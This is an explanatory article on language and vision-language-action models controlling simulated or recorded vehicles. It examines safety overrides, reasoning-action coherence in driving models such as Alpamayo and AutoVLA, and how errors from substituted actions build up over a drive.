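A better fallback responds to the traffic. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an earlier system by Rudolf and colleagues in which a safety layer removes dangerous lane changes from a driving program's options. If no safe option remains, adaptive cruise control takes over. Like IDLE, it keeps the car in its lane, but it also adjusts the speed to the vehicle ahead.

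### Simulators that refuse or overrule

Some robot simulators report more about failed commands than highway-env does. In the navigation tasks that Lee and colleagues used, the simulator reports whether each action was valid, invalid or blocked, but not why. With the original prompts and code, the model often stayed trapped around the same obstacle. The automatically revised versions recorded which direction had been blocked and told the model not to retry it immediately. The share of valid actions right after a blocked move rose from about 44% to 68%. Other changes, such as more frequent use of a depth-estimation tool after a blockage, probably contributed to this rise.

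The right reaction to a rejected command also depends on the task. One revised rule made the model step sideways after a blocked or repeated approach and then continue forward. This helped in the basic navigation tasks, but in a longer task it kept steering the model into nearby obstacles.

A decision can be right even when the command is refused. In the blocked-road test from *AutoAgent0*, Claude Opus 5 chose to pass the obstacle on the right, but its attempts to move forward and sideways failed. It reversed, tried the right side again and completed the route. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, also changed its actions but kept misreading the scene, and its run ended in a timeout with a collision.

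Some simulators accept a command and then replace it with a safer one. In *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026), a language model controls a car in simulated traffic by requesting a change in speed, $\Delta v$. The software divides this by 0.5 seconds to get an acceleration. Part of its control scheme then compares the result with the acceleration allowed by the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following another car at a safe distance, and uses the lower value:

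$$a = \min\left(\frac{\Delta v}{0.5\ \text{s}},\; a_{\text{safe}}\right).$$

The software also limits the result to between -8 and 3 m/s². Suppose the model's command is to go 1 m/s faster within half a second, which corresponds to 2 m/s², but the formula gives -1 m/s² because the car ahead is too close. The car then brakes and is 0.5 m/s slower after half a second.

The override is right because following the request could have caused a collision. But an observer who sees only the car's movement would attribute the careful driving to the model, and a researcher who compares the request with the movement might suspect a mapping error. The override can also mislead the model, whose prompt gives the car's speed, the gap to the car ahead, that car's speed, the difference between the two speeds and whether the brake light is on. The model can infer from these readings that the car has slowed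 down, but not that a formula replaced its request. It could then treat the request as too small and output a larger one.

When a model asks for an action that is illegal at that point, the poker simulator calls if the rules allow it and otherwise folds. It also stores the requested action, so a researcher studying how much risk models take can still count a raise that the game did not permit. For the ignored lane change in highway-env, the equivalent record would read "intended: left; sent: 0; executed: IDLE; reason: no lane on that side". That record helps the researcher afterwards, but the model would need the same information in its next prompt, before it decides to turn left again.

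## Do models act on the decisions they state?

Even if the action table is correct and the parser reads every reply correctly, the model may write an action that contradicts its reasoning. *Reasoning-action coherence* is the degree to which the executed action matches the action stated in the reasoning. Most evidence on it comes from simple games with few actions and from driving models that output a path.

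### The right calculation and the wrong button

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, a game with a row of coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward that varies around its own hidden average, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. An unfamiliar button may be the best one, so the model has to try new buttons now and then without wasting too many presses on bad ones.

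A standard method called upper confidence bound (UCB) gives each button a score. In the paper's worked examples, the score is

$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + \sqrt{1/n},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the button's average reward so far and $n$ the number of times the player has pressed it. In one example, green has an average of 0.54 after four presses and scores 1.04, while red has an average of 1.13 after three presses and scores 1.71, so red comes next. A button that nobody has pressed counts as infinitely promising and always goes first.

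The prompt told the model to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. Schmied and colleagues counted the reasoning as correct if the model's calculation put the right button on top, which it did 87% of the time. Even with a correct calculation, the model pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58% it made the "greedy" choice, the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper is not fully consistent about these figures. An appendix puts correct reasoning at 89%, and the introduction puts the greedy share at 64%.)

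The parser is unlikely to explain the preference for familiar buttons. It takes the last action in the reply, and if it finds no valid one, the software presses a random button. Random presses would be spread over all the buttons, so they would not favour the familiar ones.

Schmied and colleagues call this the *knowing-doing gap*. It differs slightly from a mapping error, because they compared the button the model pressed with its calculation, not with the button it had said it would press. The model may have calculated the scores correctly but decided on a familiar button anyway and pressed it, in which case the decision was bad but the grounding step worked.

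### Good diagnoses and bad orders

Newer models than Gemma2 show a similar gap. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 managed the stock of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. The models could not directly see problems such as a congested port or a failing supplier, only signs such as longer waiting times for ships. They had to write down their reasons with every order.

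All four models named between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. Deb and Krishnan then scored each model's costs on a scale where 0 is a simple ordering rule that ignores all signs of the problems and 1 is a program that calculates probabilities from those signs. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49, but Grok 4.5 scored -0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored -0.23. On average, the last two did worse than the simple rule, even though they had correctly diagnosed most of the problems.

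In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 had empty shelves and 104 units in transit, delayed by port congestion that the model had diagnosed. It reasoned that another order would only add to an oversized pipeline, so it ordered nothing. This action matched its stated decision. The model made its mistake earlier, in going from the diagnosis to the decision, so no improvement to the interface could have caught it.

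Deb and Krishnan also found that 24% to 34% of correctly diagnosed problem weeks still ended with too little stock. This is weak evidence of a failure to act, because the rate was lower (11% to 19%) in problem weeks that the models had not diagnosed. Severe problems are easier to notice and also more likely to cause a shortage.

### Does the reasoning steer the choice?

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting closer to highway-env. The model gpt-oss-20b moves through a small maze with four actions (LEFT, RIGHT, UP and DOWN). It must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it receives the whole map as text at every step.

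The *belief-action gap* is the value the model gives up by its choice, judged by its own beliefs and preferences. Okcu and colleagues estimated the beliefs $q$ with probes of the model's internal values, and inferred from its past choices how much value $g$ it places on each situation. If $T(s,a)$ is the situation that follows from action $a$ in situation $s$, the gap is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big].$$

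It is zero when the model picks the action that is best by its own lights, even if its beliefs are wrong.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning therefore seems to bring the action closer to the beliefs, but the measure is rough. The inferred preferences predicted only 29.2% of new choices before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. Okcu and colleagues also estimated the preferences separately for each condition, so the two averages may not be on quite the same scale.

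Okcu and colleagues tested this more directly by stopping the model at many points in its reasoning and forcing it to choose an action. Its preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model explicitly committed to an action in writing, its preference had almost always settled already, typically 523 tokens (words or pieces of words) earlier.

The model's written reasoning appears to influence its action rather than merely report a choice already made. Okcu and colleagues tested this by combining the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different action. The model then gave the action from the borrowed reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the action it had originally chosen for that map 13% to 17%.

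A single sentence could also change the model's choice. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had been less than 70% sure. It still switched 62.5% of the time if it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases.

In this maze, the written reasoning strongly influences the action, even when the reasoning was written for a different map. This further supports prompts like DiLu's, although a false statement in the reasoning can just as easily lead the model to choose the wrong action.

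However, in three cases the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported the wall when asked. Okcu and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and don't report how often this happened. They asked about the wall in a separate prompt, so the model may not have mentioned it in the reasoning that led to the move.

### When the action is a path

A *vision-language-action model* takes in images and text and outputs actions or a trajectory, often with written reasoning. A trajectory is a list of future positions, such as 25 coordinate pairs covering the next five seconds. Trajectories have no action IDs, so they avoid errors such as numbering the actions from one or looking up an ID in the wrong table.

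But without a list of actions, it is harder to tell which action the model chose. In a highway-env log, a 1 means that the car idled, and anyone can compare that with "change to the left lane". A path that drifts 40 cm to the left could be a hesitant swerve or imprecise lane keeping. To compare the path with a sentence, a researcher has to sort both into the same classes, and the result depends partly on where the researcher draws the boundaries. The simulator does not report an error when the sentence and the path disagree, because the car can follow a straight path whether the model wrote "steer left" or "go straight".

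A language model that picks an action from a list writes its answer as a continuation of its reasoning, but in NVIDIA's Alpamayo models a separate module generates the car's path. This module receives the reasoning, the camera data and the car's recent motion, and may rely on some of these inputs much more than on others.

### Measuring coherence on real roads

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of one thousand nine-second scenes recorded in south-west Germany. They looked for unusual situations, such as roadworks, accidents, snow and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. On an empty road, "keep going" fits almost any path, so a high coherence score there would be weak evidence that a model acts on its stated decision.

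Each model sees one or more camera images, the car's path over the last four seconds and an instruction such as "use right lane". It then reasons and plans a path for the next five seconds. Wagner and colleagues compare the reasoning with the planned path on four actions: speed and steering in the first three seconds, and speed and steering in the last two. Speed has five classes, from "decelerate strongly" to "accelerate strongly", and steering has five, from "steer to the left" to "steer to the right".

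To classify the reasoning, a small language model converts the relevant text into an embedding $z$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Every action class $c$ has a reference embedding $\mu_c$, and the text goes to the class whose embedding points in the most similar direction:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c}\, \cos(z, \mu_c).$$

Fixed rules classify the path by how far it ends to the side of a straight line. At speeds up to 60 km/h, less than 0.5 m counts as straight, 0.5 to 1.5 m as steering slightly, and more than 1.5 m as steering. Above 60 km/h, the limits are 0.2 m and 0.6 m. Similar limits on the average acceleration determine the speed class.

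The coherence score is the share of the four actions on which the text and the path agree. A scene is fully coherent only if all four agree. Even the most coherent model, Cosmos-Reason2, was fully coherent in only 50% of scenes, and the least coherent, Molmo2-ER, in 3%. Three general-purpose models gave similar results when asked to reason in Spanish or Chinese, with full coherence in 21% to 42% of scenes.

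Full coherence is a strict standard because all four stated actions must match the path. A model that matched each action 77% of the time, independently of the others, would match all four in only 35% of scenes. Writing "steer slightly left" before a path that counts as "steer left" is enough to fail. The average scores, between 0.50 and 0.77, better reflect how often individual actions match, but they are still low for a system that is supposed to do what it says.

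Some disagreements may come from the classifier misreading the text. Wagner and colleagues tested it on paraphrases such as "speed up a little", and it scored 0.95 on average, slightly better than a much larger model trained to judge driving answers. But those paraphrases were short, while the Alpamayo models write a free-form sentence about what they will do and why. The classifier's formula always returns the nearest class, however far away it is, so a sentence that mentions only steering could receive a speed class unless the software handles that case separately.

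Wagner and colleagues argue that near misses are rare, because scores hardly rise when the second-nearest class also counts as a match. That holds for the embodied (robot-oriented) and general-purpose models, whose scores rise by at most 0.05. Scores for the four models built for driving rise by 0.06 to 0.11, so borderline cases matter more for those models.

### Which is better, the stated action or the driven one?

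To find out, Wagner and colleagues carried out the four actions stated in the reasoning using a *kinematic model*, a set of equations that calculates a car's path from its speed and steering. Below 60 km/h, for example, "steer slightly to the left" aims for a point 0.98 m to the side, "steer to the left" aims for 3.29 m, and "decelerate slightly" means braking at about 1.3 m/s². They tuned these values on recordings of expert driving.

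They then scored both paths from 0 to 10 by comparing them with reference paths for the same scene. A path like the expert's scores 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed 7, reasonable driving that ignores the instruction 4, leaving the road 1, and a crash 0. Jerky or winding paths lose up to 2 points in the top three categories. A path that partly matches a reference gets a proportional share of its score, so a similarity of 0.75 to the wrong-speed reference gives 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. A plausible path that matches no reference gets 3.5, before any deduction for jerkiness or winding.

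| Model | All four actions match | Score of the model's own path | Score with stated actions | Stated actions win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 86% |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 80% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 38% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 | 76% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 | 68% |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 | 80% |
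| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 4.18 | 4.31 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85% |

The last column leaves out ties. Carrying out the stated actions raised the average score of eight models and lowered it for both Alpamayo models, which are the best planners in the test and among the least coherent. Wagner and colleagues conclude that most of the models are good planners with bad decoders (the decoder turns the plan into a path), and that the Alpamayo models are the reverse.

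The improvement is convincing for AutoVLA, OneVL and Claude Haiku 4.5, but the gains for GPT-5.6 Luna (0.05) and Gemini 3.6 Flash (0.13) are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Molmo2-ER gained the most, but it often copied the past path instead of planning a new one. The software replaced such answers with a straight line at constant speed, so some of the gain may come from outperforming this fallback.

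The kinematic model also affects the comparison because its values come from expert driving. A language model may correctly choose to steer slightly left but output the wrong distance in metres, and the kinematic model supplies that distance. A useful control would be to classify the language model's own path into the same four actions and run those through the kinematic model too. If the score rose just as much, the improvement would be due to the expert values rather than the stated plan.

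The same conversion may lower the Alpamayo models' scores. When Wagner and colleagues fed in the expert's own actions, the kinematic model scored only 5.93 out of 10, because four coarse commands cannot reproduce a skilled driver's path. Alpamayo 2 already scored 5.06 with its own path. Part of the drop in its score may therefore come from rounding a precise path to coarse commands rather than from a worse decision in the text.

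All of this scoring is *open-loop*: the model plans once and the other road users do not react, so the model never has to deal with the consequences of a bad start. In a separate check, the planning scores had a correlation of 0.59 with scores from full driving simulation. That is higher than the correlation for distance from the expert's path, but a model could still rank quite differently in traffic that responds.

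### What happens when the reasoning is removed or changed

If a model's path follows from its reasoning, removing the reasoning should make the path worse. Wagner and colleagues removed the reasoning from the four models built for driving, and the planning scores hardly changed. OneVL lost 0.06 points, and the other three gained between 0.04 and 0.16.

They also corrupted the reasoning of the two Alpamayo models by raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, until the text was nonsense. The paths remained mostly sensible. They could not run this test on AutoVLA because temperature also affects its path. The test would have been pointless for OneVL because a separate part of the model writes the text, and the path does not depend on it.

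*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* describes a more precise test. The researchers kept the camera images unchanged, edited the model's reasoning and let the model produce a new path. One edit turned "nudge left" into "nudge right", for example. Since any change of wording might move the path a little, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

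$$\Delta = d_{\text{edit}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}},$$

where $d$ is the average distance between the new path and the original one. The table gives the results in metres for three models on the same set of driving recordings. The last row, for comparison, is the change when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete the reasoning | 0.67 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |
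| replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| rewrite the decision | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| negate the decision | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| blank the cameras | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA reacts more to removing the text than to changing its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 reacts to the meaning, but even rewriting the decision moves its path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras does. Alpamayo-R1, which has the same architecture without the later reinforcement learning, reacts consistently less to changed decisions. This suggests that training can strengthen the connection between the stated decision and the path.

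A response a fifth the size of the camera effect is not necessarily weak, because a nudge is a small manoeuvre. For Alpamayo-1.5, the rewritten decision moved the end of the path by about 2.1 m more than a paraphrase did, which is a noticeable change on the road. The distance does not show whether the path moved in the direction the new text called for.

In a separate test of the unedited outputs, the researchers took the scenes in which the model had stated a move to the left or right and checked which side the path ended on.

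| Model and recordings | Path ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | not reported |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

For both Alpamayo models, the result is about what a coin toss would give, but the endpoint is a crude measure of direction. On a road that bends to the right, a car that nudges left within its lane still ends up to the right of its initial heading. The Alpamayo models often state small nudges around parked trucks or barriers, and the bend of the road could easily outweigh these. AutoVLA's 7 m gap suggests much larger moves, such as turns at junctions, where the endpoint measures direction well. Some of the difference between the models may therefore come from the kind of manoeuvre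 they describe.

The bend of the road cannot explain all of the results. In another test, the researchers edited the camera images to erase an object, such as a parked truck, that a model had named as the reason for its action. The models stopped mentioning the object and gave new reasons. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated action from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed almost the same.

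AutoVLA's path ends on the stated side about nine times out of ten, yet it barely moves when someone changes the stated decision. A likely explanation is that AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, which the text and the path can each follow independently. High coherence between the text and the path therefore does not prove that the reasoning produced the action.

### A model that writes "stop" and drives on

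Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, placed a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 m ahead of the car in a simulator and gave the scene to Alpamayo-1.5. Of the paths it produced, 58.1% took the car into the space the obstacle occupied.

The model had detected the obstacle. Each scene was paired with a copy that lacked only the obstacle, and a simple probe could tell the two apart almost perfectly from the model's internal visual data, with an area under the curve of 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

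The written reasoning had little influence on the braking. In one test, Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead so that it stood across the lane. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned driving distance changed by only 0.41 m. Turning the vehicle also changed the image, so this test does not isolate the effect of the text. At 8 m, most paths already braked almost to a standstill, which left limited room for a stronger reaction. A separate test, in which the researchers exchanged the reasoning between scenes, also suggests that the text had little influence. Of all the inputs they manipulated, the text had the smallest effect on the distance driven.

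The car's own recent motion affected Alpamayo-1.5's planned distance more than any other input. Removing it changed the distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. If the car has been going fast, the model tends to plan a path that keeps it going fast. This matters for interpreting the edits to the reasoning, because their effects were measured against blanking the cameras, which itself has only a minor influence on how far the model plans to drive.

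Unlike Wagner and colleagues, Cercola and colleagues also let the model replan repeatedly as the car moved, but this did not fix the problem. Inserting a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead raised frontal collisions from about one run in four to about four in five, although gentle braking would have been enough to avoid the vehicle. In another test of 24 scenes, a car ahead stopped and only braking could prevent a collision. The model slowed by about 2 m/s and hit the car in 13 of them.

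The path generator might simply have been unable to brake in time. To test this, Cercola and colleagues left the trained model unchanged and added a correction while it generated the path. The generator starts with random noise and turns it into a path $x$ in small steps. At each step, the correction pushes the path away from positions beyond a safe stopping point:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + h\,v(x, c) - \eta\,\nabla E(x, s).$$

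Here $v$ is the model's own change to the path given its inputs $c$, $h$ is the step size, $E$ is a penalty that grows as the path passes the stopping point, $s$ describes the obstacle and $\eta$ sets the strength of the push. With the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that hit it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and all the remaining cases were at 8 m, where the larger vehicles left no room to stop. Collisions with the stopping car fell from 13 to zero. The generator could brake all along, but the obstacle information had too little influence on it.

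A similar failure can occur when a model chooses from a list of manoeuvres. Senna, another driving model, names its decision in words instead of drawing a path. It chose to slow down or stop in 12% of scenes with an obstacle and in 12% of matching scenes without one, although it often correctly mentioned the stopped vehicle. The decision was wrong before the grounding step, so even perfect grounding would not have corrected it.

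### A lost plan or an unused one?

These results have two possible explanations. A model may make a sound plan but convert it into a path that doesn't follow it, or the stated plan may never have influenced the path. Comparing the text with the action cannot show which happened, because both produce the same mismatch.

The six embodied and general-purpose models that Wagner and colleagues tested more plausibly form a plan and then lose it when they write the path. They write their reasoning first and then have to write 25 pairs of coordinates, which is much harder than writing a 2 after "Turn-right". Their stated actions are usually better than their paths, and the maze experiment shows that written reasoning can change a language model's choice. But nobody has tested this explanation directly by removing or editing the six models' reasoning.

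The evidence suggests that models built for driving generally do not use the plans they state. OneVL is designed so that its text cannot influence its path. When AutoVLA's stated action and path disagree, the stated action is better 86% of the time, yet the model's planning score does not drop without the stated actions, so it mostly does not use them. Results for the Alpamayo models are mixed. Editing Alpamayo-1.5's stated decisions does affect its path, and on average its paths are better than its stated actions, but in front of an obstacle it can write "stop" and keep driving. A rule that always follows the path, or always follows the text, would fail in some of these scenes.

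The two readings need different fixes. If the plan gets lost, ordinary code should do the conversion. The model names an action and a controller works out the path, as highway-env already does. This is less precise, since even the expert's own actions scored only 5.93 in this form. It also gives the text full control over the car, so a bad decision or a parsing error directly affects how the car drives.

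If the plan had no influence on the path, asking the model for longer or better reasoning will not improve its driving. Developers can train the model to follow its stated decision, or they can use the missing information to correct the path directly. Cercola and colleagues did the latter, with a correction that does not need the written reasoning. Using an obstacle position estimated from the model's own visual data instead of the exact position, the correction reduced the share of paths that hit an obstacle at new locations from 65.0% to 11.7%. The estimation method did not work in a second simulator, and even after they refitted it there, it had trouble telling a stopped car from a moving one.

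The written reasoning could at least help decide when to brake. Adding it to a simple visual detector raised the share of dangerous scenes that triggered the correction from 71% to 87%, and false alarms from 11% to 18%. Adding it to a better detector raised that share by only 0.9 percentage points, but raised false alarms by 16.7 points.

Editing the reasoning would be an easy way to find out which repair a system like DiLu needs. A researcher could change "Turn-right" to "Turn-left" in the model's finished reasoning and have the model rewrite only the action number. If the number changes from 2 (turn right) to 0 (turn left), it depends on the stated decision, and any remaining errors lie in the conversion. If it stays at 2, the model is basing the number on something other than the stated decision.

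## What does one substituted action cost?

A mapping error can cause a crash or make no difference, depending on the traffic at that moment. Suppose a car is closing at 10 m/s on a slower vehicle 30 m ahead. The time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is 3 seconds. The model decides to move to the clear left lane, but the simulator runs IDLE. One second later, the gap is 20 m and the time to collision is 2 seconds.

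The model can choose the lane change again, but there is less room to make it. The table's last column gives the constant deceleration that would just avoid contact, which is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap.

| Seconds idled | Gap | Time to collision | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 m | 3 s | 1.7 m/s² |
| 1 | 20 m | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 2 | 10 m | 1 s | 5.0 m/s² |
| 3 | 0 m | 0 s | too late |

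If the car needs 1.5 seconds to get clear of the vehicle ahead, it can still change lanes after one idle second but not after two. The second error therefore has far worse consequences than the first, although both replace the same action.

On an empty road, the same error does almost no harm, because the car stays in a lane that is just as good. The gap to the car ahead is not enough to tell whether the error is dangerous. When DiLu decided to change lanes behind car 368, the gap was almost the same as in this example, but car 368 was pulling away, so running IDLE instead would not have brought a collision any closer.

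Some errors cause problems other than reduced safety. In another case from Wen and colleagues, the model's instructions were to reach the rightmost lane and leave the motorway. The time to collision was 13.6 seconds in the car's own lane and 4.8 seconds in the lane to the right. The model decided to move right. If IDLE had run instead, the time to collision would have stayed higher, but the car might have missed its exit. This error would improve a score based only on time to collision.

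In general, the cost of running action $a$ in state $s$ instead of the intended action $a^*$ is

$$c(s, a) = Q(s, a^*) - Q(s, a),$$

where $Q$ is the expected reward for the rest of the drive if the given action runs now and the grounding step makes no further errors. The cost is negative when an error happens to prevent a crash. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define the largest such cost over all states and actions as the *recoverability parameter*. They use it for programs that imitate an expert. Here, the model with a perfect grounding step takes the expert's place.

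### Errors over a whole drive

If each decision has a probability $p$ of a mapping error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in $n$ decisions is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

DiLu makes 30 decisions per drive. If errors are independent and occur in 2% of decisions, the chance of at least one error in a drive is $1 - 0.98^{30}$, or about 45%. To keep 95% of drives free of errors, the error rate would have to be below about 0.17%.

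The agent in *Jev with Foresight* decides every half second, so it makes 60 decisions in the same time. With a 2% error rate per decision, 70% of its drives would contain at least one error. But each wrong action would last only half as long, so error rates per decision are hard to compare between systems that decide at different intervals.

Many mapping errors are correlated. If a parser reads the lane number instead of the action ID, it may fail every time the model makes the same decision in the same lane. Substituting IDLE makes this worse because it leaves the car in nearly the same situation. The model will probably choose the same lane change again, and the same fault will block it.

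In the example above, a collision requires three idle seconds in a row. If errors are independent and occur 2% of the time, the probability is $0.02^3$, or 8 in a million. If a fault blocks every lane change to the left, the collision is almost certain unless the model decides to do something else, such as brake. An average error rate can hide such a fault. If 2% of a model's decisions are lane changes and all of them fail, the error rate is 2%, but the car can never overtake.

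### How the cost can grow with the length of the drive

An early error can spoil everything after it, so the number of errors does not determine their total harm. Researchers have studied this problem in *imitation learning*, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a short derivation of the worst case.

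Let $H$ be the number of decisions in a drive and $\epsilon$ the error rate. Assume that the first error ruins that step and every later one. The first error falls on decision $t$ if the previous $t - 1$ decisions were correct and this one is wrong, which has probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. It then costs the remaining $H - t + 1$ steps. The expected loss is therefore

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H - t + 1) \le \epsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2} \le \epsilon H^2.$$

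The simple bound $\epsilon H^2$ grows with the square of the number of decisions because a longer drive has more chances for a first error and more steps to lose after it. At a 2% error rate, the expected loss is 7.7 steps for 30 decisions, where the bound gives 18, and 25.6 steps for 60 decisions. If each error spoiled only its own step, the expected losses would be 0.6 and 1.2 steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the same quadratic bound for any task in which one step costs between 0 and 1. They point to problems where the loss really does grow this fast. They also prove a second bound for tasks where a mistake does limited damage. If a single wrong action, followed by correct ones, adds at most $u$ to the total cost, then the extra cost over $T$ steps is at most

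$$u\,T\,\epsilon.$$

The proof replaces the faulty driver with a perfect one, one step at a time, starting from the end of the drive. Each of the $T$ replacements saves at most $u\epsilon$ on average, so the total loss is at most $uT\epsilon$. If an error loses at most five steps' worth of driving, 30 decisions with a 2% error rate lose at most 3 steps on average. The second bound returns to 18 only when one error can lose the whole drive.

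Highway driving has both kinds of error. A collision ends a DiLu run, so an error that causes one loses every remaining step, but most substitutions do not cause a collision. If one in twenty did, the rate of collision-causing errors would be 0.1%, and the expected loss from collisions would be about 0.46 steps per drive. The quadratic bound is therefore very loose for ordinary motorway traffic, and much tighter in dense traffic or where a lane ends.

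A program that imitates an expert may also make more mistakes once it leaves the situations in its training data. A wrong action table doesn't become more error-prone in this way, because it maps 0 to the same action wherever the car is. Other faults may get worse after an error. For example, if the error leaves the car in a crowded scene, the model's reasoning will contain more small numbers, which gives a poorly written parser more chances to pick the wrong one.

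A program may also fail to recover from a mistake when recovery is possible. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a task in which one correct action repairs any mistake. A program that learned only from recordings of the expert can still incur the quadratic loss on this task, because it may not have learned that action. A faulty interface can prevent recovery even when the model chooses the right action. If the interface always turns LANE_LEFT into IDLE, choosing LANE_LEFT again doesn't help. The model then has to brake, but highway-env ignores SLOWER when the target speed is already at its minimum.

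Later research suggests that quadratic growth is less common in practice than the worst case implies. Foster and colleagues trained programs to copy experts in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and the loss relative to total reward did not grow with task length. Their theory explains how many demonstrations a program needs to become accurate. It does not reduce the loss from a fixed 2% error rate, so it gives no direct reason to worry less about an interface that keeps making the same mistake.

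The worst case can be more severe for models that output a path or continuous controls. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the program copies the expert closely on the expert's own route. Highway-env's action list gives some protection because its low-level controller shrinks small deviations by steering the car back to the centre of the target lane, though it does this even if the target lane is wrong.

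### How idling protects the score

An error that makes the car idle can also improve its safety score. Anvar and colleagues' study of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B shows how well a car that hardly ever changes lanes can score. They compared both models with a neural network trained to drive by reinforcement learning for 50,000 steps. All three chose from the same five actions and drove 100 times on each road. The speeds below come from the study's speed score, which runs from 0 at 20 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s.

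| Road | Driver | Drives without a collision | Lane changes per drive | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | reinforcement learning | 89% | 4.47 | 26.8 m/s |
| Highway | Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.06 | 22.3 m/s |
| Highway | Gemma3-12B | 91% | 0 | 20.7 m/s |
| Highway-fast | reinforcement learning | 79% | 3.61 | 26.4 m/s |
| Highway-fast | Qwen3-14B | 72% | 0.03 | 22.6 m/s |
| Highway-fast | Gemma3-12B | 94% | 0 | 20.5 m/s |
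| Merge | reinforcement learning | 73% | 1.07 | 27.4 m/s |
| Merge | Qwen3-14B | 31% | 0.01 | 25.6 m/s |
| Merge | Gemma3-12B | 75% | 0 | 21.4 m/s |

Highway-fast is a lighter version of the highway task that takes less time to simulate. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) describes it as having three lanes, 20 vehicles and 30-second drives. Gemma had its best result there, with 94% of drives free of collisions. It drove at almost the lowest speed on the scale and never changed lanes.

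The simulator is part of the explanation. The other cars drive faster than a car at 20 m/s and pull away from it, so after a while few are close enough to hit. Anvar and colleagues warn that this can make extreme caution look better than it is. Their reinforcement-learning program also became slower as it became safer. Between 20,000 and 50,000 training steps on the highway, its collision-free drives rose from 63% to 89%, while its lane changes fell from 9.01 to 4.47 per drive. An unnoticed fault that removed lane changes could therefore be mistaken for an improvement.

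The merge results show that staying in the lane is not safe on every road. On the merge road, Qwen changed lanes about once in 100 drives and crashed in 69 of those drives, at a much higher speed than on the other roads.

Scores that include speed are lower when a car idles, but they may not expose the idling. Wen and colleagues compared DiLu with GRAD, a reinforcement-learning program whose reward is 0.2 for each step without a crash, plus up to 0.8 for speed on a scale from 10 to 32 m/s. A car that stays at 20 m/s for 30 steps earns 16.9 points, and one that stays at 25 m/s earns 22.4. The slower car earns about a quarter less, but still more than a car that drives at 25 m/s and crashes within the first 22 steps. The highway task in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* also rewards driving in the rightmost lane. A car that is stuck there because its lane changes fail would keep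 collecting that reward.

*LA-RL* (2025), which combines a language model with reinforcement learning in highway-env, treats a higher time-to-collision score as safer but notes that a very high score may indicate excessive caution. It also measures how well a driver times its lane changes, which would be more likely than the time-to-collision score to reveal a driver that never changes lanes.

### Was it caution or the wrong number?

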